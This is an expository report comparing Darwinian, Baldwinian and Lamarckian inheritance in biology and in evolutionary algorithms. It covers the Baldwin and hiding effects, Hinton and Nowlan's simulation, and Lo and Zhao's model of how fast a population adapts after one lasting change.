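# When Inheriting Acquired Characters Speeds or Hinders Adaptation

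## Two kinds of inheritance and how models compare them

Acquired characters are inherited when a parent passes on to its offspring changes that it underwent during its life, whether through learning, use, exposure or injury. Suppose a bird hatches with a weak inclination to look for insects under bark, and at the start of the season does so on one in five visits to a tree. The local trees have plenty of insects under their bark, and by the end of the season the bird looks there on four in five visits. Its chicks might hatch with this new habit and look under bark on four in five visits from their first day out. Or they might hatch with the parent's original inclination, one in five, and have to learn the rest themselves.

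In that same wood, the chicks with the ready-made habit are better off. But if the insects have meanwhile moved into the leaf litter, those chicks are worse off, because they start further from what they now need to do. Biologists and computer scientists have built models to work out how these gains and losses add up over many generations, and their answers differ considerably. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers use the same words differently and have different ideas of what it means for a population to do well.

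### Genotype, phenotype and carry-over

Paenke (2008), in *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning*, defines the genotype as an individual's heritable information and the phenotype as its physical state, including behaviour. The bird's inborn inclination is part of its genotype, and its behaviour at the tree is part of its phenotype. The genotype develops into the phenotype under the influence of the environment, and learning then changes the phenotype further. Mutation is random change in the genotype, for instance through copying errors. Selection determines which individuals reproduce.

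Fitness has two meanings. Biologists usually mean relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual can expect given the rest of the population. In evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed solutions to a problem, it usually means absolute fitness, a score that doesn't depend on the other individuals. The program then uses this score to choose which individuals reproduce.

Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, define genotype and phenotype without reference to biological material. The genotype is whatever passes from one generation to the next, and the phenotype is whatever determines survival and reproduction. A chemical tag on DNA that survives into the offspring is therefore part of the genotype, just as a gene is. Under these definitions, organisms inherit acquired characters if anything that happens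 to a parent changes what it transmits, by any mechanism.

Under Darwinian inheritance, offspring receive what the parent itself inherited, apart from mutations. Learning may have helped the parent raise more young, but the offspring do not inherit what it learned. Under Lamarckian inheritance, offspring receive some or all of what the parent acquired. Selection operates in both cases. The names are conventional but historically poor. Jablonka (1998) recounts in *The Inheritance of Acquired Characters* that Darwin himself believed offspring inherit acquired characters, and proposed that tiny particles from all over the body carry them to the reproductive organs. Paenke, who sees Darwin's theory as an extension of Lamarck's, prefers the term "biological inheritance" for the Darwinian case.

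The two kinds are the ends of a scale. In Paenke's simulations an individual inherits an inclination *x* and learning raises its chance of behaving well to *p*. Its offspring then start, before mutation, from

*x′* = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*x*,

where λ is the carry-over, the fraction of the acquired change that the offspring start with. For the bird, *x* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.8. With λ = 0 the chicks start at 0.2, with λ = 1 they start at 0.8, and with λ = 0.5 they start halfway, at 0.5.

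*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the letter λ differently, for the share of the remaining gap to the optimum that learning and transmission together remove in one generation. This report calls that share the closing fraction, ℓ, to distinguish the two. If the best possible inclination is 1, the bird starts with a gap of 0.8 and closes three quarters of it by learning. With a carry-over of one half, its chicks start with a gap of 0.5, so ℓ is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A slow learner that transmits everything can have the same ℓ as a quick learner that transmits little, so a result stated in terms of ℓ does not show how much of the effect is due to learning and how much to inheritance.

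These works also use different Darwinian benchmarks, and Lo and Zhao's is much weaker for judging Lamarckian inheritance. In Paenke's model, individuals learn at every value of λ, and learning improves their own chances of reproducing even when their offspring inherit none of it. Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case has no learning or mutation, so the population can improve only if some members already have the right behaviour and outbreed the rest.

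### No, weak and pure Lamarckism

The carry-over formula requires the inherited disposition and the acquired change to be measured on the same scale, so that a fraction of the change can be added to the disposition. A muscle and a stretch of DNA have no common scale. Paenke therefore gives a more general definition, which compares an individual's initial genotype with its final one and distinguishes three grades.

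There is no Lamarckism if a given genotype leads, on average, to the same resulting genotype in every environment. There is weak Lamarckism if, for at least one genotype, two different environments lead to different results on average. Pure Lamarckism requires the altered genotype to produce, without learning, the same phenotype on average that the parent reached with learning, whatever the parent's genotype and whatever it learned. The definitions use averages because mutation and development both involve chance. The bird's family is purely Lamarckian at λ = 1, where a chick that has learned nothing tries the bark four times in five. Values of λ between 0 and 1 give weak Lamarckism.

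Under weak Lamarckism, the change in the offspring need not be useful or resemble anything that happened to the parent. It would count if heavy exercise in the parent led to a different eye colour in the offspring. Most people who argue about Lamarck mean something stronger, that offspring start out closer to what the parent became. The carry-over formula expresses this stronger idea, so using it in a model means assuming that whatever is passed on moves offspring toward what the parent learned.

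Paenke also infers from the definition of the pure grade that inherited learning is hard to observe while the offspring are learning too. Suppose an observer visits the wood at the end of the next season and finds the chicks trying the bark four times in five. They may have inherited the habit, or they may equally have hatched at one in five and learned it from the same trees as their parent did, in which case the likeness between the generations is not evidence of inheritance. The observer could just as easily miss inheritance that did occur. If the insects have moved to the leaf litter, the chicks may have inherited the bark habit in full and lost it before the observer arrived.

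An unequivocal test of Lamarckian inheritance needs an environment in which the offspring can learn nothing about the trait, or some way to switch off their learning. This is trivial in a simulation, where the programmer can set the learning parameter to zero or read the genotype directly. It is much harder with animals, because a newborn starts responding to its surroundings at once and the experimenter has to know in advance which surroundings it would learn from. It is therefore far easier to determine by simulation what Lamarckian inheritance would do for a population than to determine by field observation whether a given population has it.

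### Weismann's barrier

People took the inheritance of acquired characters for granted for more than two thousand years, and the German biologist August Weismann did more than anyone else to end that belief. He held that only the hereditary substance in the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, passes to the next generation, so changes to the body's other cells are not inherited. Biologists later named this separation between germ cells and the rest of the body the Weismann barrier. The argument goes back to an 1885 essay, according to the article on Weismann's 1892 book *The Germ-Plasm* in Arizona State University's Embryo Project.

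Jablonka explains why Weismann rejected the inheritance of acquired characters. He reviewed the supposed evidence for it and found it inadequate or fictitious. Jews, for instance, had circumcised their sons for some 3,000 years and still had to repeat the operation in every generation. Weismann also believed that cells permanently alter their hereditary material as they specialise into liver or skin, so they can no longer supply everything a new individual needs. The most important objection, in Jablonka's view, was that he could not conceive of how information about an acquired change could be passed on. If exercise enlarges a muscle, something would have to carry information about that change to the sex cells and translate it from the chemistry of muscle into the quite different chemistry of heredity.

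In *The Germ-Plasm*, Weismann accepted that the environment can modify the hereditary substance directly, as temperature does in butterflies. By Paenke's definitions, that already counts as weak Lamarckism. Weismann denied that a changed organ or habit could alter the germ cells. Rivoire and Leibler's equations have separate terms for feedback from the phenotype to the transmitted genotype and for the direct effect of the environment on that genotype, so a model could include either effect without the other.

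The barrier is not universal. Jablonka notes that in all plants and many animals, body cells can turn into sex cells and take their acquired variations with them. Bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR, that inserts pieces of viral DNA into their own genomes, which Rivoire and Leibler cite as a striking case of a useful trait that the environment induces. Mammals, however, do seem to have a barrier. In mice, the cells that will become eggs and sperm erase and reset many of the chemical marks on their DNA.

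This patchwork is one reason a theorist may set the biological mechanisms aside and ask whether a barrier to inheriting acquired characters would be advantageous. Rivoire and Leibler reason that mechanisms of inheritance are themselves subject to selection, and that few physically possible things are missing from biology. If some lineages erase acquired changes from their germ cells, there may be conditions in which they outgrow lineages that don't, perhaps because their offspring don't inherit the parent's injuries. A model can test this by letting offspring inherit any mixture of genotype and acquired phenotype and finding which mixture gives the fastest growth. If a barrier never comes out best, its origin must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the chemistry. Even if one does, it might have arisen in nature for an unrelated reason, so the test is better at ruling explanations out than at confirming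 them. Designers of artificial systems can choose either kind of inheritance, so they only need to know which works better.

### Three measures of success

"Works better" can mean at least three things, and a good part of the confusion in this literature comes from running them together.

One is the speed of adaptation after a single lasting change. Lo and Zhao change the environment once and follow the population's growth regret, which is the expected log growth it loses per generation by not behaving optimally. Their adaptation time is the number of generations until the regret falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value, such as a tenth. Their adaptation rate is the exponential rate at which the regret shrinks in the long run. A population that improves slowly at first and quickly later can have a high adaptation rate despite a long adaptation time. Neither quantity measures how well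 the population copes with the next change. If conditions reverse every generation, a lineage that adjusts fully to the current conditions will start the next generation with exactly the wrong behaviour.

When conditions keep changing, the natural measure is an average over many changes. Paenke averages the whole population's mean absolute fitness over generations 1,000 to 2,000, leaving out the early generations so that the starting point doesn't affect the result. Rivoire and Leibler use the long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which the population multiplies in each generation.

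The logarithm matters because growth multiplies. Suppose a population alternates between good generations, when it triples, and bad ones, when it shrinks to 0.3 of its size. Its average growth factor is 1.65, yet it loses a tenth of its members every two generations. After twenty generations it is down to roughly a third of its original size, while a population that grows by a steady factor of 1.2, a lower average, is about 38 times its original size. Rivoire and Leibler rely on a general result about two populations in the same fluctuating environment. The one with the higher long-run growth rate almost surely outgrows the other without limit, and if total numbers are capped, the slower one dies out.

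Comparing plain averages can therefore give the wrong ranking. In Paenke's case the risk is small because the phenotype that suits the environment reproduces only twice as much as the one that doesn't. With scores of 2 and 1 for the two phenotypes, the plain average and its logarithmic counterpart differ by at most about 0.09.

The last measure is the final quality reached, which makes sense only when the target does not move. Paenke reports that when Whitley and colleagues compared the two kinds of inheritance on a set of standard optimisation problems, Lamarckian inheritance found good solutions much sooner on every problem, but Darwinian inheritance eventually found better ones on some. Most of the experiments that Paenke reviews stop after a fixed and fairly short run, so a Lamarckian win in them may reflect only faster early progress.

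### The cost of writing back

All three measures usually leave out the resources needed to translate a learned change back into a form that offspring can inherit. Paenke ignores what it takes to build and maintain this "backward machinery" in order to compare the two kinds of inheritance on adaptation alone, and Lo and Zhao's equations for the Lamarckian case have no term for it either. In software, the translation can take almost no computation, because many programs use the same representation for what evolves and what learns, and need only copy the learned solution into the genotype. Where the two representations differ, the program has to run development in reverse, and Paenke cites a warning that this computation may quickly become intractable. Nobody has found general machinery in cells for turning proteins back into DNA. Francis Crick, who formulated the rule that sequence information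 does not flow from protein to DNA, thought such machinery unlikely to exist because the forward translation is already so complicated.

The omission favors Lamarckian inheritance, but some of the bias is in the other direction. Rivoire and Leibler also leave out the resources their mechanisms require, including those that keep variation out, such as correcting copying errors or holding development to a fixed course. They warn that suppressing all variation in this way may take a prohibitive amount of resources. A germline barrier that needs dedicated machinery, like the resetting of marks in mice, uses resources too. Where a model finds only a narrow advantage for either kind of inheritance, including these demands could reverse it.

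## Learning on a fixed problem, with and without inheritance

If the insects stay under the bark for good, chicks that hatch with their parent's habit never have to unlearn it. Even so, inheriting what a parent learned isn't a pure gain in every simulation of an unchanging problem. Part of the reason is that learning can speed up or slow down evolution even when offspring inherit none of it. Seeing what inheritance adds therefore requires comparing three populations: one that doesn't learn, one that learns but passes on only what it was born with, and one that passes on what it learned. Computer scientists often call these Darwinian, Baldwinian and Lamarckian, respectively, though the first two both have Darwinian inheritance.

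### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning can steer evolution without the inheritance of acquired characters. An animal that learns a useful behaviour is more likely to survive and breed, and its offspring inherit the dispositions that made the learning possible. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so selection favours descendants that need less of it, and after many generations the behaviour may become instinctive. Paenke uses "Baldwin effect" in a broad sense for any effect of uninherited learning on the speed or direction of evolution, and in a narrow sense for cases where what individuals used to learn also becomes genetically determined.

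Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the effect on a deliberately extreme problem. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, which helps the organism only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to set them. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor any organism over another until one has all 20 correct.

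Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One form makes the connection, another leaves it out, and the third, written "?", installs a switch that the organism sets by learning. The organism learns by trying random settings of all its switches, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the good network. An organism with even one wrong fixed gene can never find that network.

Organisms that find the network early have more offspring. In Paenke's reconstruction, fitness is 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of tries left when the search succeeds. For organisms whose fixed genes are all correct, this formula gives an expected fitness of about 1.3 with fifteen open switches, 7.9 with ten, 19.4 with five, and 20 with none. Without learning, an organism one gene short of the answer has a fitness of 1. Learning therefore puts a slope around what was a single fitness spike,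 and selection can move the population up that slope. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes the same effect in terms of genes, saying that learning gives value to a partial set of them that would otherwise be useless.

In Paenke's rerun, with 1,000 organisms per generation, the wrong genes become rare and the right ones common within 50 generations. Some question marks remain even after several thousand generations. Replacing the last five brings almost no further advantage, and because the simulation has no mutation, a gene form lost by chance can't come back.

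In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, populations that could not learn never solved the problem. A population has to keep the right combination of connections as well as find it, and sexual reproduction makes that difficult. An organism with the right combination that mates with an ordinary one will usually have offspring with some wrong connections, and without learning those offspring have no advantage. On average, the organism leaves fewer than one offspring as good as itself, so the combination dies out even if it appears repeatedly. With learning, the average is above one.

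Fifty generations of 1,000 make 50,000 organisms, about a twentieth of the number of possible networks. The search looks much less efficient when measured in guesses. A single generation can make up to a million of them, and a million random guesses would include the good network about six times in ten. Hinton and Nowlan's claim is about organisms. They argue that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a new organism, and takes far less time and energy. That's plausible for a bird poking at bark, but less so for an animal finding out which mushrooms are poisonous, because a wrong guess could kill it.

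According to Paenke, the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that an asexual population much larger than 1,000 would find the optimum quickly without any learning. Among a few million organisms with random fixed genes, a few would have the good network from the start. They would pass it on intact, and with a fitness of 20 against everyone else's 1, they would soon take over. Learning is therefore needed in this simulation as much because the population is small and the organisms mate as because of the shape of the problem.

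Hinton and Nowlan held that the Baldwin effect matters only where the problem would be hard to search without learning, and they left open whether natural problems are like that. Yamauchi (2004), in *Baldwinian Accounts of Language Evolution*, adds that for genes to take over a learned behaviour, the individuals that learn it must be genetically close to those that would be born with it. The simulation guarantees this closeness by using one gene per connection, but Yamauchi thinks it is very unlikely for something as complex as language.

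### When learning hides genetic differences

Lynch, in *Surviving the apocalypse*, reran the simulation with ten genes and varied the number of tries per lifetime. Populations with 2, 10 and 100 tries took about 32, 6 and 3 generations to reach an average fitness of 2, on a scale from 1 to 10. More learning helped at the start, but the question marks then disappeared much more slowly with 100 tries than with 2, because organisms with many question marks did nearly as well as organisms with none.

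Selection depends on differences in how much individuals reproduce. If learning brings everyone to nearly the same performance, those born with better genes no longer leave more offspring. Giles Mayley named this the hiding effect. A simulation of insect learning by the biologist Daniel Papaj, which Paenke reanalyses, shows how strong the effect can be. Each insect is born with an inclination between 0 and 1 to use the only host plant. Over 100 trials its behaviour moves towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly, and its average behaviour over its life determines its fitness.

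In Papaj's equations, two insects with inborn inclinations of 0.25 and 0.75 have fitnesses of 0.44 and 0.94 without learning, so the second has more than twice as many offspring. With a learning rate of 0.06 per trial, their fitnesses rise to 0.984 and 0.998, and the second insect's advantage falls to about 1.4 percent. The difference is then so small that the inborn inclination almost stops evolving.

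If learning has no fitness cost, the population loses little by this. If it does have a cost, an insect born better adapted needs less learning and stays ahead, so selection can still act on the difference. Mayley found that the cost of learning and the degree to which genes interact are among the main influences on the hiding effect.

### The gain function

Paenke worked out a rule for telling which way learning will push. Write *f*(*x*) for the fitness of genotype *x* without learning and *f*ₗ(*x*) for its fitness with learning. The gain function is their ratio,

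*g*(*x*) = *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*(*x*).

Learning speeds up evolution if *g* rises towards the fitter genotypes, slows it down if *g* falls, and makes no difference if *g* is constant. The table gives Paenke's example of a weak genotype at 0.5 and a strong one at 0.75. Its last column shows how far selection moves the average genotype in one generation if the population starts with equal numbers of both.

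| | Fitness of weak | Fitness of strong | Strong ÷ weak | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.025 |
| Learning, rising gain | 0.56 | 1.07 | about 1.9 | 0.039 |
| Learning, falling gain | 1.44 | 1.75 | about 1.2 | 0.012 |

Evolution is slowest in the bottom row, even though learning raises everyone's fitness far more there than in the middle row. The strong individual gains slightly more fitness than the weak one, 1.00 against 0.94, but the weak one's fitness almost triples while the strong one's a little more than doubles. Each one's share of the offspring depends on the ratio of their fitnesses.

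The rule assumes that individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, that mutation has no preferred direction, and that fitness rises steadily over the range of genotypes in the population. It is exact for one generation and approximate after that, because the learning and non-learning populations have by then moved to different genotypes. It also doesn't predict how long a population will take to cross a stretch of poor genotypes to reach better ones, because that depends on rare events and the rule covers only average behavior.

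Within those limits it accounts for both simulations. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, everyone without the good network has a fitness of 1 unless they learn, so the gain equals the fitness with learning, which rises as correct genes replace open switches. In Papaj's, the gain is smaller for better genotypes at every learning rate and lifespan.

Both effects also appeared in a single experiment on fruit flies by Mery and Kawecki, published in 2004, which Paenke describes as the first biological evidence that learning influences evolution. The flies could lay their eggs on pineapple or orange, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid on one of the two. In some populations, the flies first had a chance to learn to avoid the other fruit, because the experimenters laced it with a bitter chemical before the test and then replaced it with fresh fruit.

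After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the inborn preference with no bitter chemical present. Selection for pineapple had raised the share of eggs laid on pineapple from 42 percent to 48 percent without learning and to 55 percent with it. Selection for orange had raised the share laid on orange from 58 percent to 72 percent without learning, but only to 66 percent with it.

Paenke suggests that learning helps most when flies have a moderate inborn preference for the right fruit. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit seldom sample the right one, and flies that already prefer the right one have little left to learn. The gain from learning would then rise with the preference to a peak between 42 and 58 percent and fall beyond it, which fits the results. But the experiment had only two starting preferences, each tied to a different fruit (pineapple or orange), so it can't separate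 the effect of the starting preference from the effect of the fruit. Paenke also simulated flies with a gain function of this shape and got the same pattern. Because the simulation assumed this shape, it shows only that the explanation is coherent. Mery and Kawecki discuss several other explanations.

### Adding inheritance

If offspring start where their parents finished, the hiding effect no longer holds the population back in the same way. Selection may still be unable to distinguish individuals that started with good genotypes from those that learned quickly, but the genotypes improve anyway because learning changes them directly. Adaptation should therefore be fast, as it was in the comparison by Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, though some of the final solutions there were worse.

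Whitley and colleagues also modelled a simple evolutionary algorithm to explain how inheriting learning can lead to a worse final solution. On some functions, a population without learning and a population that inherits its learning both settle on the same local peak, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall, while a population with uninherited learning reaches the best one. The mathematical part of their argument covers only four-bit strings and an infinitely large population, so it shows that such functions exist but not how common they are.

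The trap is easiest to see with ten positions in a row. Suppose position 3 is a low peak worth 5 points and position 8 is a high peak worth 10. Positions 1 to 5 lie on the slopes of the low peak, and positions 6 to 10 on the slopes of the high one. Learning takes an individual to the top of whichever peak's slope it was born on. Mutation shifts its offspring by one position.

A population that starts on the lower slopes and doesn't learn gathers at 3. A mutant at 4 scores less than those at 3, and selection removes it. With inherited learning, everyone born between 1 and 5 climbs to 3 and passes on 3. The population loses its diversity within a generation, and only a single jump of three positions would get it onto the slopes of the high peak. With uninherited learning, everyone born between 1 and 5 scores the same 5 points, so lineages can drift among these positions without losing points.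 Eventually one of their offspring is born at 6, learns its way to 8 and scores 10.

The hiding effect is useful here because, on a landscape with several peaks, it preserves the genetic variety that a population needs to get off a low peak. On a single smooth hill, it only slows the population down. Inheriting what was learned destroys that variety, so the population converges early, becoming uniform before it has found the best solution.

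Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, proved a related result for traps of different sizes. In their benchmark, a string of bits must be set correctly block by block, and within an unfinished block the score leads away from the correct setting. They considered an algorithm with one parent and one offspring per generation. As the blocks get longer, the number of generations needed to solve the problem rises steeply without learning and with inherited learning, but its order of growth stays the same with uninherited learning. A population of one has no diversity to lose, so the freedom to wander presumably explains this advantage by itself. When the computation for learning is also counted, the ranking depends on how the programmer implements learning, though uninherited learning still ranks first for all but the shortest blocks.

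Benito and colleagues also ran the three kinds of evolution on two problems about networks, with 7,500 test networks in each of six collections. The first problem is to find the largest set of points with no links between them. In a collection of large random networks, the average set had 30.7 points without learning, 37.8 with inherited learning and 42.1 with uninherited learning. Uninherited learning did better than inherited learning in five of the six collections and slightly worse in the sixth. The second problem is to divide the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and on this the two kinds of learning did almost equally well. The population without learning came last every time, but the comparison favours the learners because each offspring counted as one evaluation against the budget, however much learning it did.

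In the first problem, learning only removes points from a set until no two are linked. Offspring that inherit this learning inherit the deletions, including those of points that a different repair would have kept. Some of the advantage of uninherited learning may come from this restriction, so the problem isn't a clean test of inherited learning in general.

If inheritance brings speed and its absence brings variety, a mixture might do better than either. Houck and colleagues tested this by writing the learned solution back into the genotype with some probability. Some individuals therefore pass on everything they learned and others nothing, so unaltered genotypes remain in the population. This differs slightly from a carry-over of one half, where every offspring receives half the change. Paenke reports that some mixture beat both extremes over a range of fixed problems. According to Benito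 and colleagues, Houck's group considered partial inheritance the most robust choice across problems, but found that the best probability varied from one problem to the next.

Benito and colleagues found no systematic advantage for mixtures in their own experiments. Of the write-back probabilities they tried (0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9), the best in most cases was 0.15 on the problem where uninherited learning was strong and 0.9 on the other, so the best mixture was usually the one closest to the better pure form. The two findings needn't conflict, because Benito's group chose the probability separately for each collection of networks, and a compromise is most useful to someone who can't find out beforehand which extreme will suit the problem.

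The amount of computation learning takes can matter more than whether offspring inherit what was learned. Ku, Mak and Siu (2000), in *A Study of the Lamarckian Evolution of Recurrent Neural Networks*, evolved networks with internal loops, which keep a trace of earlier inputs. The networks had to produce an output that depended on a symbol received five steps earlier. Learning alone got stuck at an error of about 0.08, and evolution alone reached 0.030 in four minutes of computing. When every new network also learned by a simple, rather inaccurate rule and wrote the result back into its genes, the error after four minutes was 18 percent of that reached by evolution alone.

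A more accurate but much slower learning rule did very badly when every new network used it. Ku and colleagues also tested it with only one network learning every 20 generations. After 20,000 generations the error was 0.0136, less than half that of evolution alone. But each generation took so much longer that evolution alone still had a lower error after equal computing time.

Ku and colleagues left uninherited learning out of these tests because it had done worse in their earlier work on similar networks. They suspect that learning changed too many of the network's connections, and changed them too much, for mutation and recombination to be likely to reproduce those changes in the genes. Yamauchi raises the same difficulty for language. This difficulty may also explain why uninherited learning did so much better on Benito's problems, where the genotype is a list of chosen points and learning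 changes that same list.

*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) varied the penalty for learning in simulated agents that gather resources according to how well a string of bits matches their environment. When conditions stayed constant, inherited learning raised fitness fastest if the penalty was small, and no learning was best if it was large. Uninherited learning came in between. This ranking is weak evidence for the common belief that Lamarckian algorithms are better for most problems, which Turney disputes in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*. If a closer match always brings in more resources, the population has no low fitness peak to get stuck on, so the test leaves out the main advantage of uninherited learning, which is helping populations escape such peaks.

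## How fast a population adapts after one lasting change

Simulations of fixed problems suggest that inheriting what parents learned usually speeds up early progress, but they give no formula for how much time it saves. Lo and Zhao derive one for a population whose environment changes once and then stays the same. Their model has no low peaks to get stuck on, and learning always moves behaviour in the right direction, so conditions are about as favourable to inherited learning as they could be. Even so, a population with a little inherited learning can adapt more slowly than one with none.

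### Growth in a shared environment

The model builds on an earlier one by Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, in which each individual makes a single choice between two actions. Suppose each bird in the wood chooses one place to feed, under the bark or in the leaf litter. In any generation the insects are in only one of the two places, so the same choice is correct for every bird. Birds that chose correctly have *m* young each, and the others have none. A bird's inclination *f* is the probability that it chooses bark, and its young inherit it.

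In an example from Brennan and Lo, one action succeeds in 60 percent of generations, the other in the remaining 40 percent, and success brings three offspring. If searching bark is the first action, a bird that always chose bark could expect 1.8 young, but a lineage of such birds would die out the first time the insects were in the litter. If every bird instead chooses bark with probability 0.6, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in bark generations and 1.2 in litter generations, or about 1.53 per generation in the long run. The lineage grows fastest when its inclination matches the probability *p* that bark is the right choice, even though each bird could expect more young by always choosing the likelier place.

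The proof is short. In a large lineage, a fraction *f* of the birds choose correctly in bark generations and a fraction 1 − *f* in litter generations. The average logarithm of the growth factor is therefore

*I*(*f*) = log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

where the logarithms are natural ones. Its slope, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), is zero only at *f* = *p*. Growth regret is the difference between *I*(*p*) and *I*(*f*):

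*R*(*f*) = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero only if the two sets agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. A lineage that splits evenly between bark and litter when bark is right nine times in ten loses 0.37 per generation, while one that chooses bark nine times in ten when the odds are even loses 0.51. Close to the optimum, regret is approximately (*f* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), so halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter.

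Regret matches the Kullback–Leibler divergence only when reproduction is all-or-nothing and all individuals share the same environment. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) relaxes each assumption in turn for an action that is right 80 percent of the time. If individuals that take it at the wrong time still leave a tenth as many offspring as successful ones, the best inclination rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. If each individual faces its own independent conditions, a lineage does best by always taking the likelier action, because its members no longer all fail at once.

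### Selection replaces individuals and learning changes them

Lo and Zhao suppose that the probability of bark being right changes permanently from *p*_old to *p*_new. A small share *q* of the birds, the adapted lineage, already has the inclination *p*_new when the change comes. The others, the maladapted lineage, still have *p*_old. Since a bird's success depends only on where it looks, the whole population grows just as a single lineage with the average inclination would. The distance between that average and the new optimum, leaving aside its sign, is

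gap = (1 − *q*) × |*f* − *p*_new|,

where *f* is now the inclination of the maladapted lineage. The gap can shrink because fewer birds are maladapted or because the maladapted birds are less wrong. Selection does the former by replacing birds, and inherited learning does the latter by changing them.

In the Darwinian version, *f* stays at *p*_old and only *q* changes. A bark generation multiplies the adapted lineage by *mp*_new and the maladapted one by *mp*_old, so the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) grow by a factor of *p*_new/*p*_old. A litter generation changes the odds by a factor of (1 − *p*_new)/(1 − *p*_old). The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in an average generation by

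Δ = *p*_new log(*p*_new/*p*_old) + (1 − *p*_new) log((1 − *p*_new)/(1 − *p*_old)).

This is the formula for growth regret applied to the old behaviour in the new environment, because the adapted lineage's growth advantage, Δ, equals the growth the others lose by behaving as they used to. Once nearly all the birds are adapted, the maladapted share and the gap both shrink in proportion to e^(−Δ*t*), where *t* is the number of generations. Regret depends on the square of the gap, so it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2Δ*t*), which makes the Darwinian adaptation rate 2Δ.

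With inherited learning, the maladapted lineage closes a fraction ℓ of its remaining distance to the optimum in each generation. After *t* generations, (1 − ℓ)^*t* of the original distance is left. Regret declines as the square of this fraction, so its long-run rate of decline is −2 log(1 − ℓ).

Selection also operates in the Lamarckian version, but it doesn't add its 2Δ to the rate, because learning removes the difference between lineages that selection acts on. As the learners approach the optimum, the adapted lineage's advantage shrinks each generation to about (1 − ℓ)² of its previous value. These advantages add up to a finite total even over unlimited time, so the adapted lineage never takes over. The population adapts because the maladapted birds' descendants change.

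### The delay from rarity

The rate 2Δ doesn't depend on how many birds were adapted at the start, but the time to adapt does. While the adapted lineage is rare, it can grow by 8 percent a generation for a long time without noticeably changing the population's average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. They prove that the expected adaptation time grows like log(1/*q*₀)/Δ as the initial adapted share *q*₀ shrinks. If *q*₀ is zero, a Darwinian population never adapts.

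Inherited learning removes this dependence. Every maladapted bird's lineage starts to improve in the first generation, even if no bird in the wood has the right inclination. For any given ℓ above zero, the expected adaptation time stays below a fixed limit, however small *q*₀ is.

Researchers who study human cultural change draw the same distinction. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) discuss guided variation, in which people improve a practice by trial and error and then pass on the improved version. They point out that guided variation works however much variety the population has, whereas selection is weaker when there is less variety to act on, and they say that guided variation could be described as a form of Lamarckism. In the simulations in *Chapter 3 Biased transmission*, a trait that people prefer to copy spreads in an S-shaped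 curve, slowly at first because few people have it to copy from, while a trait that individuals switch to by themselves spreads fastest at the start.

### From 0.40 to 0.60

In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the optimum moves from 0.40 to 0.60, one individual in 10,000 is already adapted, and ℓ is 0.10. That makes Δ about 0.081, so the adapted lineage outgrows the other by about 8 percent in an average generation. In 200,000 simulated histories, selection alone took an average of about 145 generations to cut regret to 1 percent of its starting value, against 22 with inherited learning. The long-run rates differ much less, at 0.162 for selection alone and 0.211 with inherited learning.

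A calculation by hand gives the same two numbers. To reduce regret to a hundredth, the population must narrow its gap to about a tenth. Without learning, the adapted lineage must therefore grow from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10. Each bark generation multiplies the lineage's odds by 1.5 and each litter generation divides them by 1.5, so it needs 29 more bark generations than litter generations. In the new environment, that difference grows by 0.2 per generation on average, so reaching 29 takes about 145 generations (29/0.2).

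Little changes in most of those generations. The adapted share takes 60 generations on average to pass 1 percent, by which time regret has fallen by less than 3 percent. It takes 115 to pass one half. The Darwinian time also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 59 generations, because a run of litter generations sets the adapted lineage back. With inherited learning, the gap falls to a tenth once 0.9^*t* is about 0.1, which happens at *t* = 22 in nearly every history. The adapted lineage contributes almost nothing to this, typically growing from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000.

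Every tenfold drop in the initial adapted share adds about 28 generations to the Darwinian time and almost nothing to the Lamarckian time. If half the population were adapted from the start, selection alone would need about 40 generations and inherited learning about 20. So the ratio of 145 to 22 depends heavily on the choice of 1 in 10,000 as the initial share.

Lo and Zhao's Darwinian birds don't learn, so the comparison leaves out birds that learn but pass nothing on. The equations still allow a rough calculation for such birds. If maladapted birds closed a tenth of the gap during their lives and their young started again at 0.40, they would behave as if their inclination were 0.42 in every generation. The adapted lineage's advantage would fall from 0.081 to 0.065, and regret would take about 175 generations to fall to 1 percent of its own starting value. The population would lose less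 growth at the start but, because of the hiding effect, would adapt more slowly than with no learning at all. The saving in Lo and Zhao's example therefore comes entirely from inheritance.

### How fast learning has to be

Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate if −2 log(1 − ℓ) is greater than 2Δ, which rearranges to

ℓ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

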